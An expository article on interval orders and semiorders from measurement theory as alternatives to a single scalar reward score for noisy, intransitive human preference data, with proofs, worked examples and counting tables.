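# Interval orders as an alternative to a single reward score for noisy preference data

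## How does a single score represent preferences, and when does it fail?

An interval order is a ranking that gives each item a range of values instead of one number. One item counts as better than another only when its whole range lies above the other's. This suits people who cannot tell close options apart. The idea comes from measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent observations such as "this sound is louder" or "this cup tastes better". The usual alternative is to give each item a score, a single real number that is higher for better items. Economists call such a score a utility function. Developers of language models train a second model, called a reward model, on people's preferences to score the first model's answers. The benefit that ranges might add depends on which preferences a score can already represent.

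Both fields start from pairwise preference data. A person compares two items, such as two poems that a chatbot wrote for the same request, and judges which is better. The notation x ≻ y means that the person judges x better than y. This preference is strict, so x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x. A pair is undecided when neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x holds. The person may value the two items equally, may not notice the difference because it is too small, or may be unable to weigh one item's merits against the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes equal value ("indifference") from a missing or impossible comparison ("incompleteness"), but whether a score exists depends only on the pattern of decided and undecided pairs.

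Preference data does not always record when an annotator is undecided. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert compares several forms for collecting judgments. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, had a tie button. The scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had eight points and no middle, so annotators had to favor one answer. If an annotator cannot tell which answer is better, a forced choice is recorded the same way as a real preference. Lambert adds that even when the form allows degrees of preference, almost everyone reduces the judgments to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training.

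### Weak orders and the representation theorem

A weak order is in effect a ranking that allows ties. Strict preference is a weak order when it meets two conditions. First, x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x. Second, if x ≻ z, then any other item y is worse than x, better than z, or both. It follows that strict preference and being undecided are both transitive. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z, and if the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) are undecided, then so is (x, z).

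The theorem that links weak orders to scores is short. On a finite set of items, strict preference is a weak order if and only if there is a function u that gives each item a real number, such that

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y).

*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) states the result in this form as background for testing preference models. Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* list an equivalent version among the results that first-year economics students prove.

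A counting argument proves this. Let u(x) be the number of items worse than x. If x ≻ z, then z and everything worse than z are also worse than x, so x has the higher count. If x and z are undecided, the same items are worse than each of them, so their counts are equal. Conversely, any assignment of numbers produces a weak order, because "greater than" and "equal to" are both transitive on the real numbers.

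A complete and transitive preference on a finite set always has a score, because each option can be scored by the number of options ranked below it. The encyclopedia entry mistakenly says that such a preference may lack a score, but the counterexample it cites, which Gérard Debreu published in 1954, needs an uncountably infinite set. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits Georg Cantor with the theorem that a score also exists on any countable set, which covers any collection of texts a model could write.

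Suppose there are four answers, where a is better than all the others, d is worse than all the others, and b and c are undecided. Counting how many answers each one beats gives scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and −2 represent the same preferences equally well, as does any other list that keeps the order and keeps b and c equal. Only the order of the numbers carries meaning, so we can't conclude from the scores that a is three times as good as b, or that the step from a to b is larger than the step from b to d. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat how far the observations determine the numbers as the second basic problem of measurement. Temperature readings leave the zero and the unit open but allow comparisons between differences, which a ranking alone does not.

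### Luce's cups of coffee

As a description of people, the theorem is weakest in its rule that being undecided is transitive. The economist W. E. Armstrong questioned this rule in 1939, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce later gave the objection its best-known form. Suzuki quotes the original example, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five cubes. The person is undecided between each cup and the next but prefers the first to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a thousand cups, each differing from the next by a single grain.

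Number the cups c₀ to c₄₀₀ and suppose that some score u represents the drinker's preferences. Then:

1. Each cup and its neighbour are undecided, so u(c₀) = u(c₁), u(c₁) = u(c₂), and so on to the end.
2. Equality passes along the chain, so u(c₀) = u(c₄₀₀).
3. The drinker has c₀ ≻ c₄₀₀, so u(c₀) > u(c₄₀₀), which contradicts line 2.

The example works with three cups instead of a long chain, if the outer two differ noticeably but the middle one doesn't differ noticeably from either. Similarly, a reader may prefer the first of three article summaries to the third but have no preference between the second and either of the others.

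Letting the score fall a little from each cup to the next does not solve the problem, because u(c₀) > u(c₁) would mean, by the rule of the theorem, that the drinker prefers c₀ to c₁, which is false. The falling scores become useful only under a different rule, where one item counts as better if its score is higher by more than some threshold. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) allowed intransitive indifference, gave axioms for one class of it, and showed that this class corresponds closely to a utility with a just noticeable difference. Interval orders generalize his scheme by letting the threshold vary from item to item.

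### From comparisons to a reward model

The theorem deals with settled judgments. Real annotators give different answers to the same question, and the standard way to get scores from such data is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of item a. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person chooses a over b at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

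where P(a ≻ b) refers to a single answer, which may go the other way next time. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, but doubling the scores does, so here the differences carry meaning: each one stands for a definite frequency of choice. That extra meaning is only as good as the model's assumption that frequencies follow the formula.

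The coffee drinker seems less of a problem for this model. If the score falls by 0.01 with each cup, the model predicts that the drinker picks the less sweet of two neighbouring cups 50.25 per cent of the time, a preference nobody would notice, and picks the first cup over the last 98 per cent of the time. But the basic formula describes only forced choices, so it assigns no probability to the answer "neither", which a drinker might give when comparing neighbouring cups.

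A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it to the recorded comparisons by adjusting the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below. The penalty keeps shrinking as the chosen answer's lead grows. A forced choice between two nearly equal answers therefore pushes their scores apart just as a confident choice would, unless other comparisons pull them back together.

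Developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works on average scores, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose one version of the language model produces answer a half the time and answer d half the time, while another always produces b. If a scores 3, b scores 1 and d scores 0, the first version has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. If b scores 2 instead, the ranking of the answers is unchanged, but the second version has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. An error in the size of a gap can therefore change what the language model learns even when every pair of answers is in the right order.

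### Four troubles under one name

Lambert doubts that people's preferences meet the conditions for a scalar reward. He says preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, become intransitive in complex cases, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one number. This is a lecturer's summary without measurements, but practitioners will recognise the problems. However, "intransitive", like "noisy", covers several problems that need different remedies.

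Luce's cups form a chain of undecided pairs. The drinker's answers are not mistakes and would be the same tomorrow. Strict preference among the cups is transitive, but indecision is not. Interval orders are designed to represent this pattern, which a score with ties cannot do however many answers the researcher collects.

Random errors can make a person's preferences look cyclic when they are not. Suppose a person has the settled order a ≻ b ≻ c but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, independently on each question. If a researcher asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. Asking about each pair nine times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of getting any one pair wrong to less than one in a thousand. Researchers can't make this correction with a dataset that has only one answer per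 pair.

Luce worked on both problems. His 1956 theory covers options that are too close to tell apart, and his 1959 choice model covers answers that err at random. Answers can also vary without error. In the random preference models that Davis-Stober and colleagues study, a person who is unsure draws a new ranking from a set of possible rankings each time someone asks, and answers faithfully from it. Interval orders can help with both kinds of variation, because overlapping ranges can mark the comparisons that the answers leave open, but someone then has to decide how much evidence should separate two ranges.

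Choice frequencies can also be stable and well measured but still not fit any score. Suppose that over thousands of answers people choose a over b 73 per cent of the time, b over c 90 per cent, and a over c 80 per cent. The majorities agree on a ≻ b ≻ c, so a score can represent the ranking. But a's score is further above c's than b's is, so any model in which the probability rises with the difference in scores predicts that a beats c more than 90 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, predicts 96 per cent. Collecting more data will not remove the misfit.

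Frequencies like these make sense if some pairs are harder to compare than others. For example, b and c might be two versions of the same recipe, one plainly better written, while a is a different dish. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models that combine utility with a measure of distance between the options, so that the same gap in utility can produce a larger majority in one pair than in another. It proves that the only testable implication of this class of models is moderate transitivity. Roughly, when majorities favour a over b and b over c, the majority for a over c must be at least as large as the smaller of the two. The invented figures satisfy this condition, since 80 is more than 73. An interval order contains no probabilities, so testing it against such figures requires a rule for turning percentages into strict preferences.

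Ranges still cannot represent a true cycle, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, that persists when the questions are repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher George Schumm. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 is preferred to box 2 because its red ball is noticeably nicer and the other colours seem equal. Box 2 is preferred to box 3 on green in the same way, and box 3 to box 1 on blue. Within each colour, the judgments follow the same pattern as the three cups of coffee: one ball is preferred to another, and the third is neither noticeably better nor worse than either. Ranges could represent any one colour, but the cycle appears when whole boxes are compared. If one range lies wholly above a second, and the second wholly above a third, then the first also lies wholly above the third. No choice of ranges can therefore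 produce a cycle, so persistent cycles need a different kind of model.

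## What is an interval order, and how are its intervals found?

An interval order gives each item x two numbers, a lower end L(x) and an upper end U(x), with L(x) no greater than U(x). Preferences follow from the numbers by one rule:

x ≻ y exactly when L(x) > U(y).

Every other pair is undecided. That includes pairs whose intervals only touch, such as [2, 3] and [0, 2], because L(x) must be strictly larger.

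This rule can represent the coffee drinker who can tell only the outer two of three cups apart. The least sweet cup, the favourite, gets the interval [1, 1], the middle cup [0, 1] and the sweetest cup [0, 0]. The favourite's lower end, 1, exceeds the sweetest cup's upper end, 0, while the middle cup's interval overlaps both of the others. Two of these intervals are single points, which is allowed by the definition in *Interval Orders*, a section of the textbook *Applied Combinatorics*. If all the intervals are points, the rule becomes u(x) > u(y), so every ranking that a score can represent is also an interval order.

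Researchers don't observe the intervals. They have only a list of preferences, and must use it to work out whether suitable intervals exist and what they are.

### The two axioms

Whether intervals exist depends on two axioms, which Davis-Stober and colleagues state for preferences among a finite set of options:

- **Irreflexivity:** x ≻ x never holds.
- **The interval condition:** if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b (or both).

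The letters in the interval condition need not stand for four different items.

Preferences that come from intervals always satisfy both axioms. Irreflexivity holds because L(x) never exceeds U(x). The interval condition holds because, when a ≻ b and c ≻ d, the winner with the higher lower end beats both losers. If L(a) is at least as large as L(c), then L(a) ≥ L(c) > U(d), so a ≻ d. Otherwise, L(c) > L(a) > U(b), so c ≻ b.

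Transitivity is not on the list because it follows from the two axioms. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Putting x, y, y and z in place of a, b, c and d, the interval condition gives x ≻ z or y ≻ y. Irreflexivity excludes y ≻ y, so x ≻ z. The axioms also rule out cycles. If a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, then transitivity gives a ≻ c, and combining this with c ≻ a gives a ≻ a, which irreflexivity excludes. Transitivity shortens any longer cycle by one item at a time until it reaches the same contradiction.

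### The two-plus-two pattern

The interval condition is stronger than transitivity. Suppose someone wants a text to read aloud at a birthday party, and a chatbot writes two poems, a and b, and two speeches, c and d. The person prefers a to b and c to d, but can't choose between any poem and any speech. These preferences are transitive, but they violate the interval condition, which here requires a ≻ d or c ≻ b. This is the two-plus-two pattern, in which two pairs are decided and the other four pairs among the same items are undecided.

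Irreflexive and transitive preferences form an interval order unless they contain the pattern. Isaak, in *Interval order representation via shortest paths*, therefore offers its absence as an alternative definition of an interval order. To see why the two definitions agree, suppose that a ≻ b and c ≻ d, but neither a ≻ d nor c ≻ b. Any preference between an item of one pair and an item of the other would imply one of the two missing preferences. If a ≻ c, for example, then a ≻ c ≻ d gives a ≻ d. If d ≻ a, then c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b gives c ≻ b. The remaining cases work the same way, so all four pairs with one item from each preference must be undecided, which is the pattern.

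Searching raw preference data for the two-plus-two pattern is not enough, because the data may not be transitive. The cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a has only three items, too few to contain the pattern, but no intervals can represent it. A researcher has to check transitivity as well, or check the two axioms directly.

Scores have their own, smaller forbidden pattern. Pouzet and Zaguia (2018), in *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups*, define a weak order as one in which no ranked pair has a third item undecided against both. The three cups of coffee form this pattern, so three items are enough to rule out a score, whereas ruling out intervals takes at least four if the preferences are transitive.

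### Fishburn's theorem and its history

As shown above, preferences defined by intervals always satisfy the axioms. The converse is harder to prove. If strict preference on a finite set satisfies irreflexivity and the interval condition, then each item x can be assigned an interval [L(x), U(x)] such that x ≻ y exactly when L(x) > U(y). Infinite sets need more care. The theorem is usually credited to Fishburn's *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (1970). It allows intervals of different lengths, whereas Luce's 1956 theory uses one threshold for all items.

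Davis-Stober and colleagues credit Boris Mirkin with discovering the same result independently and publishing it in 1972. They add that a 1969 theorem by André Ducamp and Jean-Claude Falmagne already included it. Biró, Kézdy and Lehel (2024), in *The length polyhedron of an interval order*, trace that theorem to work on Guttman scales. A Guttman scale is a set of test questions in which anyone who passes a hard question also passes all the easier ones. Each person has an ability and each question a difficulty, and a person passes a question if their ability exceeds its difficulty.

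The analogy helps explain why an item needs two numbers. L(x) works like an ability because it determines which items x can beat. U(x) works like a difficulty because it determines which items can beat x, whereas a score uses one number to determine both.

According to Isaak, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who later founded cybernetics, anticipated the theorem in 1914. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists "A contribution to the theory of relative position" under that year and "Studies in synthetic logic" under 1915. Davis-Stober and colleagues also find the version with a constant threshold in Wiener's 1915 paper, 24 years before Armstrong and 41 before Luce. Fishburn and Monjardet revisited these papers in *Norbert Wiener on the theory of measurement (1914, 1915, 1921)* (1992), two decades after Fishburn's own theorem. Events in time are a natural example of an interval order, because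 one event precedes another if it ends before the other begins, and events that overlap have no order.

### How to construct the intervals

The finite case has a proof that doubles as a method. It takes the list of preferences and returns the intervals:

1. For each item x, write down W(x), the set of items worse than x.
2. Arrange the different sets from smallest to largest and number them W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Items with the same set share a number.
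3. Let L(x) be the number of x's own set.
4. Find the first set in the sequence that contains x, and let U(x) be one less than its number. If no set contains x, let U(x) be the highest number in use.

The method requires the sets to be nested, with each set in the sequence containing all the earlier ones. The interval condition guarantees this. If W(x) and W(y) were not nested, some item z would be worse than x but not worse than y, and some item w would be worse than y but not worse than x. Then x ≻ z and y ≻ w, but neither x ≻ w nor y ≻ z, which violates the interval condition. Conversely, any violation of the interval condition gives two sets that are not nested, so checking that the sets are nested is equivalent to checking the interval condition.

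In an example with five items, the preferences are b ≻ a, c ≻ a, e ≻ a, c ≻ b, e ≻ b and e ≻ d, and the other four pairs are undecided. Nothing is worse than a or d, so their set of worse items is W₀ = ∅. The sets for b, c and e are W₁ = {a}, W₂ = {a, b} and W₃ = {a, b, d}, and each contains the one before it.

| Item | Items worse than it | L | First set containing it | U | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
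| a | none | 0 | W₁ | 0 | [0, 0] |
| b | a | 1 | W₂ | 1 | [1, 1] |
| c | a, b | 2 | none | 3 | [2, 3] |
| d | none | 0 | W₃ | 2 | [0, 2] |
| e | a, b, d | 3 | none | 3 | [3, 3] |

The intervals reproduce the original preferences. L(c) = 2 exceeds U(b) = 1, so c ≻ b, and L(e) = 3 exceeds U(d) = 2, so e ≻ d. The intervals for c and d touch at 2, and those for c and e touch at 3, so both pairs are undecided. Item d overlaps a, b and c, although c ≻ b ≻ a. No score could represent this, for the same reason as with the coffee cups.

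Two checks show that the method works for any list that satisfies the axioms. First, no interval's upper end can be below its lower end. By irreflexivity, x is not in its own set W(x), and since the sets are nested, it is not in any earlier set either. The first set containing x therefore comes after W(x), so U(x) is at least L(x). Second, the intervals have to reproduce the preferences. If x ≻ y, then y is in W(x), so W(x) is either the first set containing y or a later one, and L(x) is greater than U(y). If x ≻ y does not hold, then y is not in W(x), so W(x) comes before every set containing y, and L(x) is at most U(y).

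The previous section built a score for a weak order by counting how many items each item beats. An interval order also needs a count of how many items beat each item. In the example, a, b, c, d and e beat 0, 1, 2, 0 and 3 items respectively, and an item with more wins has a higher lower end. They lose to 3, 2, 0, 1 and 0 items, and an item with fewer losses has a higher upper end. In a weak order, an item with more wins never has more losses, so the two counts rank the items the same way. Here b has more wins than d but also more losses, so a single score cannot order both the lower and upper ends.

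The textbook version, in *Finding a Representation of an Interval Order*, also from *Applied Combinatorics*, uses this symmetry. It lists each item's set of lower items and set of higher items, numbers both lists, and reads one endpoint from each. The two lists always have the same number of different sets, and the intervals match those from the four steps above, except that the numbering starts at 1.

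### Where the construction breaks

Suppose the person cannot decide between e and b, so e ≻ b drops out of the list and the other five preferences stay. The list is still transitive. But the items worse than c are a and b, and the items worse than e are a and d. Neither set contains the other, so there is no correct way to number them in step 2.

A researcher could number the two sets anyway. If {a, b} is W₂ and {a, d} is W₃, then L(e) = 3 and U(b) = 1, so the intervals imply e ≻ b, which the person has just withdrawn. If the sets are swapped, then L(c) = 3 and U(d) = 1, so the intervals imply c ≻ d, which the person never held.

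Choosing the numbers more cleverly would not help. The preferences c ≻ b and e ≻ d require L(c) > U(b) and L(e) > U(d). The undecided pairs (e, b) and (c, d) require L(e) ≤ U(b) and L(c) ≤ U(d). Together these give

L(c) > U(b) ≥ L(e) > U(d) ≥ L(c),

and L(c) cannot exceed itself. The four items b, c, d and e form a two-plus-two pattern.

The sets that fail to nest also show where the pattern is. Item b is in c's set but not in e's, and d is in e's set but not in c's. When preferences are transitive, taking two sets that are not nested and picking from each an item missing from the other always gives a two-plus-two pattern. With raw data, the same step may instead find preferences that are not transitive. In the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, for example, a's set is {b} and b's set is {c}, so a ≻ b and b ≻ c hold but a ≻ c does not.

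A single judgment can also determine whether a larger example is an interval order. Applied Combinatorics gives an interval order on ten items with 24 ordered pairs, and deleting one of those pairs is enough to create a two-plus-two pattern.

The failure doesn't show which judgment, if any, is mistaken. In the five-item example, adding e ≻ b or c ≻ d would restore an interval order, and so would removing c ≻ b or e ≻ d. These four repairs give different rankings, and the preferences alone give no reason to choose one over another. It may also be that no judgment is mistaken and the person has no view on how the two pairs compare, as with the poems and speeches.

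### Solving for the endpoints directly

Isaak finds the intervals differently, by treating the endpoints L(x) and U(x) as unknowns. Each preference x ≻ y requires L(x) ≥ U(y) + 1, where the 1 could be any fixed positive amount. Each undecided pair x, y requires both L(x) ≤ U(y) and L(y) ≤ U(x). Every item x must also satisfy L(x) ≤ U(x).

Each requirement limits the difference between two unknowns. Computer scientists solve such systems by drawing a network with a point for each unknown and an arrow for each requirement, and computing shortest paths. The path lengths are a solution unless the network contains a loop of negative total length, in which case no solution exists. The chain from L(c) back to L(c) above is such a loop. Isaak proves that any transitive preference that produces such a loop contains a two-plus-two pattern, which gives a second proof of Fishburn's theorem for finite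 sets.

The advantage of this method is that it accepts extra conditions, such as a minimum interval length of half a unit or a maximum of three units. Each condition adds an arrow to the network, and the algorithm stays fast. But the simple pattern test no longer works with limits on length, because an order with no two-plus-two pattern may still have no suitable intervals. Isaak describes the complete list of forbidden patterns as very messy, even for integer endpoints and a single upper limit on length.

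### The cost of checking

A researcher can check whether a list of preferences is an interval order by sorting the worse-than sets by size and comparing each one only with the next. For a thousand items, this takes roughly a million elementary steps. The obvious approach, examining every group of four items, would mean checking about 41 billion groups.

Faster methods run in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of items plus the number of preferences. One is given in *A linear-time recognition algorithm for interval dags* (1981), where a "dag" is a network of arrows without cycles. *On-line recognition of interval orders*, a 1993 report by Bouchitté, Jégou and Rampon, deals with data that arrives piece by piece. According to a review of it in Reliable Computing, linear-time algorithms were already available for data that is complete from the start.

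Collecting the judgments takes far more work. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, and the construction requires the status of each one. It treats every missing preference as an undecided pair, but in most preference datasets a missing preference usually means that nobody asked. If nobody has compared e with b, the researcher can't tell the five-item interval order from the broken version. Transitivity can fill some of the gaps, since x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z. But recorded preferences alone, however many there are, can't show that a pair is undecided.

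### What the endpoints mean

The whole numbers the construction gives are not measurements. For example, the interval for d has length 2 and the interval for c has length 1, but we can't infer from the preferences that d is twice as uncertain as c.

The preferences don't determine whether c or d has the longer interval, or by how much. Adding 98 to every endpoint that is 2 or more changes c to [100, 101], d to [0, 100] and e to [101, 101], and leaves a and b unchanged. Every preference and every undecided pair stays the same, but the interval for d is now a hundred times as long as the one for c. Adding 97 to only the original endpoints at 3 also preserves the preferences and undecided pairs, but it changes c to [2, 100] and leaves d at [0, 2], so c has the longer interval.

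Midpoints are no more reliable. In the original numbers, b and d both have midpoint 1. The first change above moves d's midpoint to 50 and leaves b's at 1. Adding 99 to every original endpoint that is 1 or more turns b into [100, 100] and d into [0, 101], which puts b's midpoint well above d's. Midpoints always agree with the preferences on decided pairs, because one interval lies wholly above the other. But for many undecided pairs, using midpoints as scores would impose an order that isn't in the preferences.

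The construction's numbers are special only because they are economical. Biró and colleagues call the result the canonical representation. It goes back to a theorem of Greenough, who showed that the smallest possible number of different endpoints equals the number of different worse-than sets, and that there is essentially only one way to achieve it. In the example that number is four, and a chain of inequalities shows why fewer won't do. Since e ≻ d, d is undecided against c, and c ≻ b ≻ a,

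L(e) > U(d) ≥ L(c) > U(b) ≥ L(b) > U(a) ≥ L(a),

so the four lower ends L(e), L(c), L(b) and L(a) must all differ. If the endpoints have to be whole numbers from 0 upwards, the canonical representation also makes each one as small as it can be. Every other representation of that kind comes from stretching the gaps between endpoints, as in the examples above.

*Applied Combinatorics* adds that every interval order has a representation in which all the endpoints are different and no interval is a single point. So the zero length of b and the contact between c and d at 2 also come from the numbering. *Le cône des représentations d'un ordre d'intervalles* shows that if each preference must leave a gap of at least some fixed size between the two intervals, the valid lists of endpoints form a convex region. Averaging two valid lists, endpoint by endpoint, therefore gives another valid list.

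Some facts about the endpoints do hold in every representation. Items c and e are an undecided pair, but the chain above shows that L(e) is always greater than L(c), because e beats d and c does not. The order of the endpoints can therefore make explicit some information about undecided pairs that a list of winners and losers only implies. Some comparisons of length are fixed as well. Item d overlaps both a and c, and b lies strictly between those two, so d's interval always covers b's and is always longer. Biró and colleagues report that Fishburn found, for interval orders in general, a system of inequalities between sums of lengths that every representation must satisfy, and proved that any lengths satisfying all of them are possible.

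Reinforcement learning depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. An interval order built only from a list of preferences cannot provide those distances, so a developer who wants to train on intervals has to get the distances from another source.

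## What does an interval measure that a score does not, and what is lost?

One possible source of distances is the threshold itself. Suppose that a person notices a difference only when it exceeds some fixed amount t, the same for every pair of items. With a score u, the rule is then

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t.

This amounts to giving every item an interval of the same length, from u(x) to u(x) + t. Luce called such preferences semiorders. If t is zero, the rule becomes u(x) > u(y) and the preference is a weak order. *Numerical Representations of Imperfectly Ordered Preferences (A Unified Geometric Exposition)* (Gilboa and Beja, 1992) treats interval orders, semiorders and weak orders as a sequence in which stricter conditions give more intuitive representations. Relaxing the conditions lets the numbers fit more preferences but changes what the numbers measure.

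### When one threshold is not enough

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 which preferences have a score and a constant threshold. In the form that Davis-Stober and colleagues give, their theorem adds one axiom to the two for interval orders:

- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then every item w satisfies x ≻ w or w ≻ z (or both).

A preference on a finite set is a semiorder if and only if it satisfies irreflexivity, the interval condition and this axiom.

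A transitive preference can violate the new axiom only through the three-plus-one pattern, where a ≻ b ≻ c and d is undecided against all three. A violation means that a ≻ b ≻ c but neither a ≻ d nor d ≻ c. Any preference between d and one of the others would imply a ≻ d or d ≻ c by transitivity. For example, d ≻ b and b ≻ c give d ≻ c.

A single threshold t can't represent a ≻ b and b ≻ c when d is undecided against both a and c. The two preferences require the scores of a and c to be more than 2t apart. But d's score must be within t of each, which puts a and c at most 2t apart.

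The pattern arises when one item is much harder to judge than the rest. An editor might easily rank three summaries of an article, then receive a fourth in a language she reads poorly and be unable to say whether it is better or worse than any of the others. Raising the threshold enough to leave the fourth summary undecided would also erase her preferences among the first three. Separate intervals avoid this by assigning the points 2, 1 and 0 to the first three summaries and [0, 2] to the fourth. The five-item example of the previous section also contains the pattern, since c ≻ b ≻ a and d is undecided against all three. That example is therefore an interval order but not a semiorder.

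A variable interval can express how hard an item is to compare, which neither a score nor a constant threshold can do. However, this difficulty has to belong to the individual item, so the threshold cannot depend on the pair. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, writes the interval rule as u(x) > u(y) + δ(y), where the threshold δ depends only on the worse item. If the upper ends of the intervals were used as the scores instead, the threshold would depend only on the better item.

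### Counting the preferences

For small sets, one can count the preferences each structure can represent. The items in this table are labeled, so a ≻ b and b ≻ a count as different preferences.

| Strict preference | Representation | Three items | Four items | Five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order (no ties) | a score with no equal values | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| Weak order | a score | 13 | 75 | 541 |
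| Semiorder | a score and one threshold | 19 | 183 | 2,371 |
| Interval order | an interval for each item | 19 | 207 | 3,451 |
| Partial order (any irreflexive, transitive preference) | not always possible with intervals | 19 | 219 | 4,231 |

Of the 75 weak orders on four items, 24 have no ties, 36 have three levels, 14 have two levels and one has all four items tied. Davis-Stober and colleagues report the figures of 183 and 207, which an earlier study needed to test the two models on people's choices.

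The two forbidden patterns explain the last two gaps in the four-item column. Each pattern uses all four items, so a four-item preference that contains one is exactly that pattern. For a three-plus-one pattern, there are four ways to choose the item that stands apart and six ways to rank the other three, which gives 24, the difference between 207 and 183. For a two-plus-two pattern, there are three ways to divide the items into pairs and four ways to choose the winner in each pair, which gives 12, the difference between 219 and 207.

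On four items, intervals can represent 132 preferences that a score cannot. A single threshold is enough for 108 of them, so most of the gain comes from having any threshold at all. On five items, a single threshold is enough for 1,830 of the 2,910 preferences that intervals add, so variable interval lengths matter more as the set grows.

These counts treat all preferences as equally likely, which is unrealistic, so they don't measure how often intervals are needed. They can still help us judge how strong the evidence from a successful fit is. Each of the six pairs among four items has three possible answers, which makes 729 combinations. Someone answering at random would produce an interval order 28 per cent of the time and a weak order 10 per cent. Finding that one person's answers about four items form an interval order is therefore weak evidence that intervals describe how that person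 judges.

### The threshold as a unit

Differences between ordinary scores have no meaning on their own, but a constant threshold puts bounds on them. If the threshold is the unit, the scores of a decided pair differ by more than 1, and those of an undecided pair differ by at most 1. Adding these bounds along a chain of items bounds the difference between the first and last scores.

Suppose Luce's coffee drinker notices a difference in sugar only when it is more than half a cube, or 50 cups along the series. Take any score with a constant threshold. The drinker is undecided at each of the eight steps in the chain c₀, c₅₀, c₁₀₀, …, c₄₀₀, so each step is at most one threshold and the scores of c₀ and c₄₀₀ differ by at most 8 thresholds. They also differ by more than 7, because c₀, c₅₁, c₁₀₂, c₁₅₃, c₂₀₄, c₂₅₅, c₃₀₆, c₄₀₀ is a chain of seven decided steps, each larger than one threshold. If the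 series were long enough to span a hundred thresholds, the same method would give the distance to within about one per cent.

Distances shorter than one threshold are only loosely determined. Cup c₂₅ must come between c₀ and c₅₀, but it can be 0.1 or 0.9 of a threshold below c₀, as long as the same distortion repeats in every later stretch of fifty cups. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) therefore describe the utility functions that come from just noticeable differences as almost unique.

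Large differences can be measured because the drinker fails to notice small ones. Someone who could tell every cup from the next would produce a complete ranking of the 401 cups, and a ranking contains no distances. The upper limits on distances come entirely from undecided pairs, so neither a dataset of forced choices nor a small set in which every pair is decided can provide them. If a ≻ b ≻ c and there are no other items, a could be 2.1 thresholds above c or 2,000.

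This measurement depends on the assumption that a noticeable step is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and this assumption also determines the shape of the score. For many sensations, the smallest noticeable change is roughly a fixed proportion of the quantity (Weber's law). If someone who wants more of a good notices only increases above 10 per cent, the score with a constant threshold is the logarithm of the quantity.

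When interval lengths can vary, there is no longer a fixed length to serve as a unit of distance. In one representation of the coffee drinker's answers, c₄₀₀ has the interval [0, 1] and c₀ has [8, 9]. Replacing every endpoint v in the series with 2ᵛ turns these into [1, 2] and [256, 512]. The endpoints keep their order, so the intervals still fit every answer, but the distance between the two lower ends grows from 8 to 255. The semiorder axioms can't be used to decide which representation is right, because they only determine whether equal lengths are possible, and whenever equal lengths are possible, unequal lengths are too.

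### Averages and sums

The first section compared two versions of a language model, one that gives answers a and d half the time each and one that always gives b. Suppose that a is between 7 and 8 thresholds above b, and b is between 2 and 3 above d. The first version's average score is then between 2 and 3 thresholds higher than the second's, whichever constant-threshold score the developer uses. If both gaps are instead between 2 and 3 thresholds, the difference could be anything from minus a half to plus a half a threshold, so the developer can't tell which version has the higher average.

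With variable intervals, even a large advantage can reverse. In the five-item example, a, b and e are at the points 0, 1 and 3. An even mixture of a and e averages 1.5, which is better than b's 1. Adding 98 to every endpoint that is 1 or more represents the same preferences, but the mixture then averages 50.5, which is worse than b's 99.

Argenziano and Gilboa use thresholds to add utilities across people, an idea they trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth. They prove that a very weak monotonicity condition on society's preferences leads to a weighted sum of individual utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their threshold. This amounts to counting the steps each person can notice. If one person can distinguish eight steps between the worst coffee and the best, and another only two, moving the first person from worst to best counts four times as much as moving the second.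 A critic could object that a person with a finer palate does not necessarily care more about coffee.

Adding items together causes a different problem. Suppose a person's preferences never depend on what two options share, so that x ≻ y implies x + z ≻ y + z for every z. Suppose also that items can be subtracted, as gains and losses of money can. Pouzet and Zaguia prove that such a preference is an interval order only if it is also a semiorder, so letting interval lengths vary adds nothing to a single threshold.

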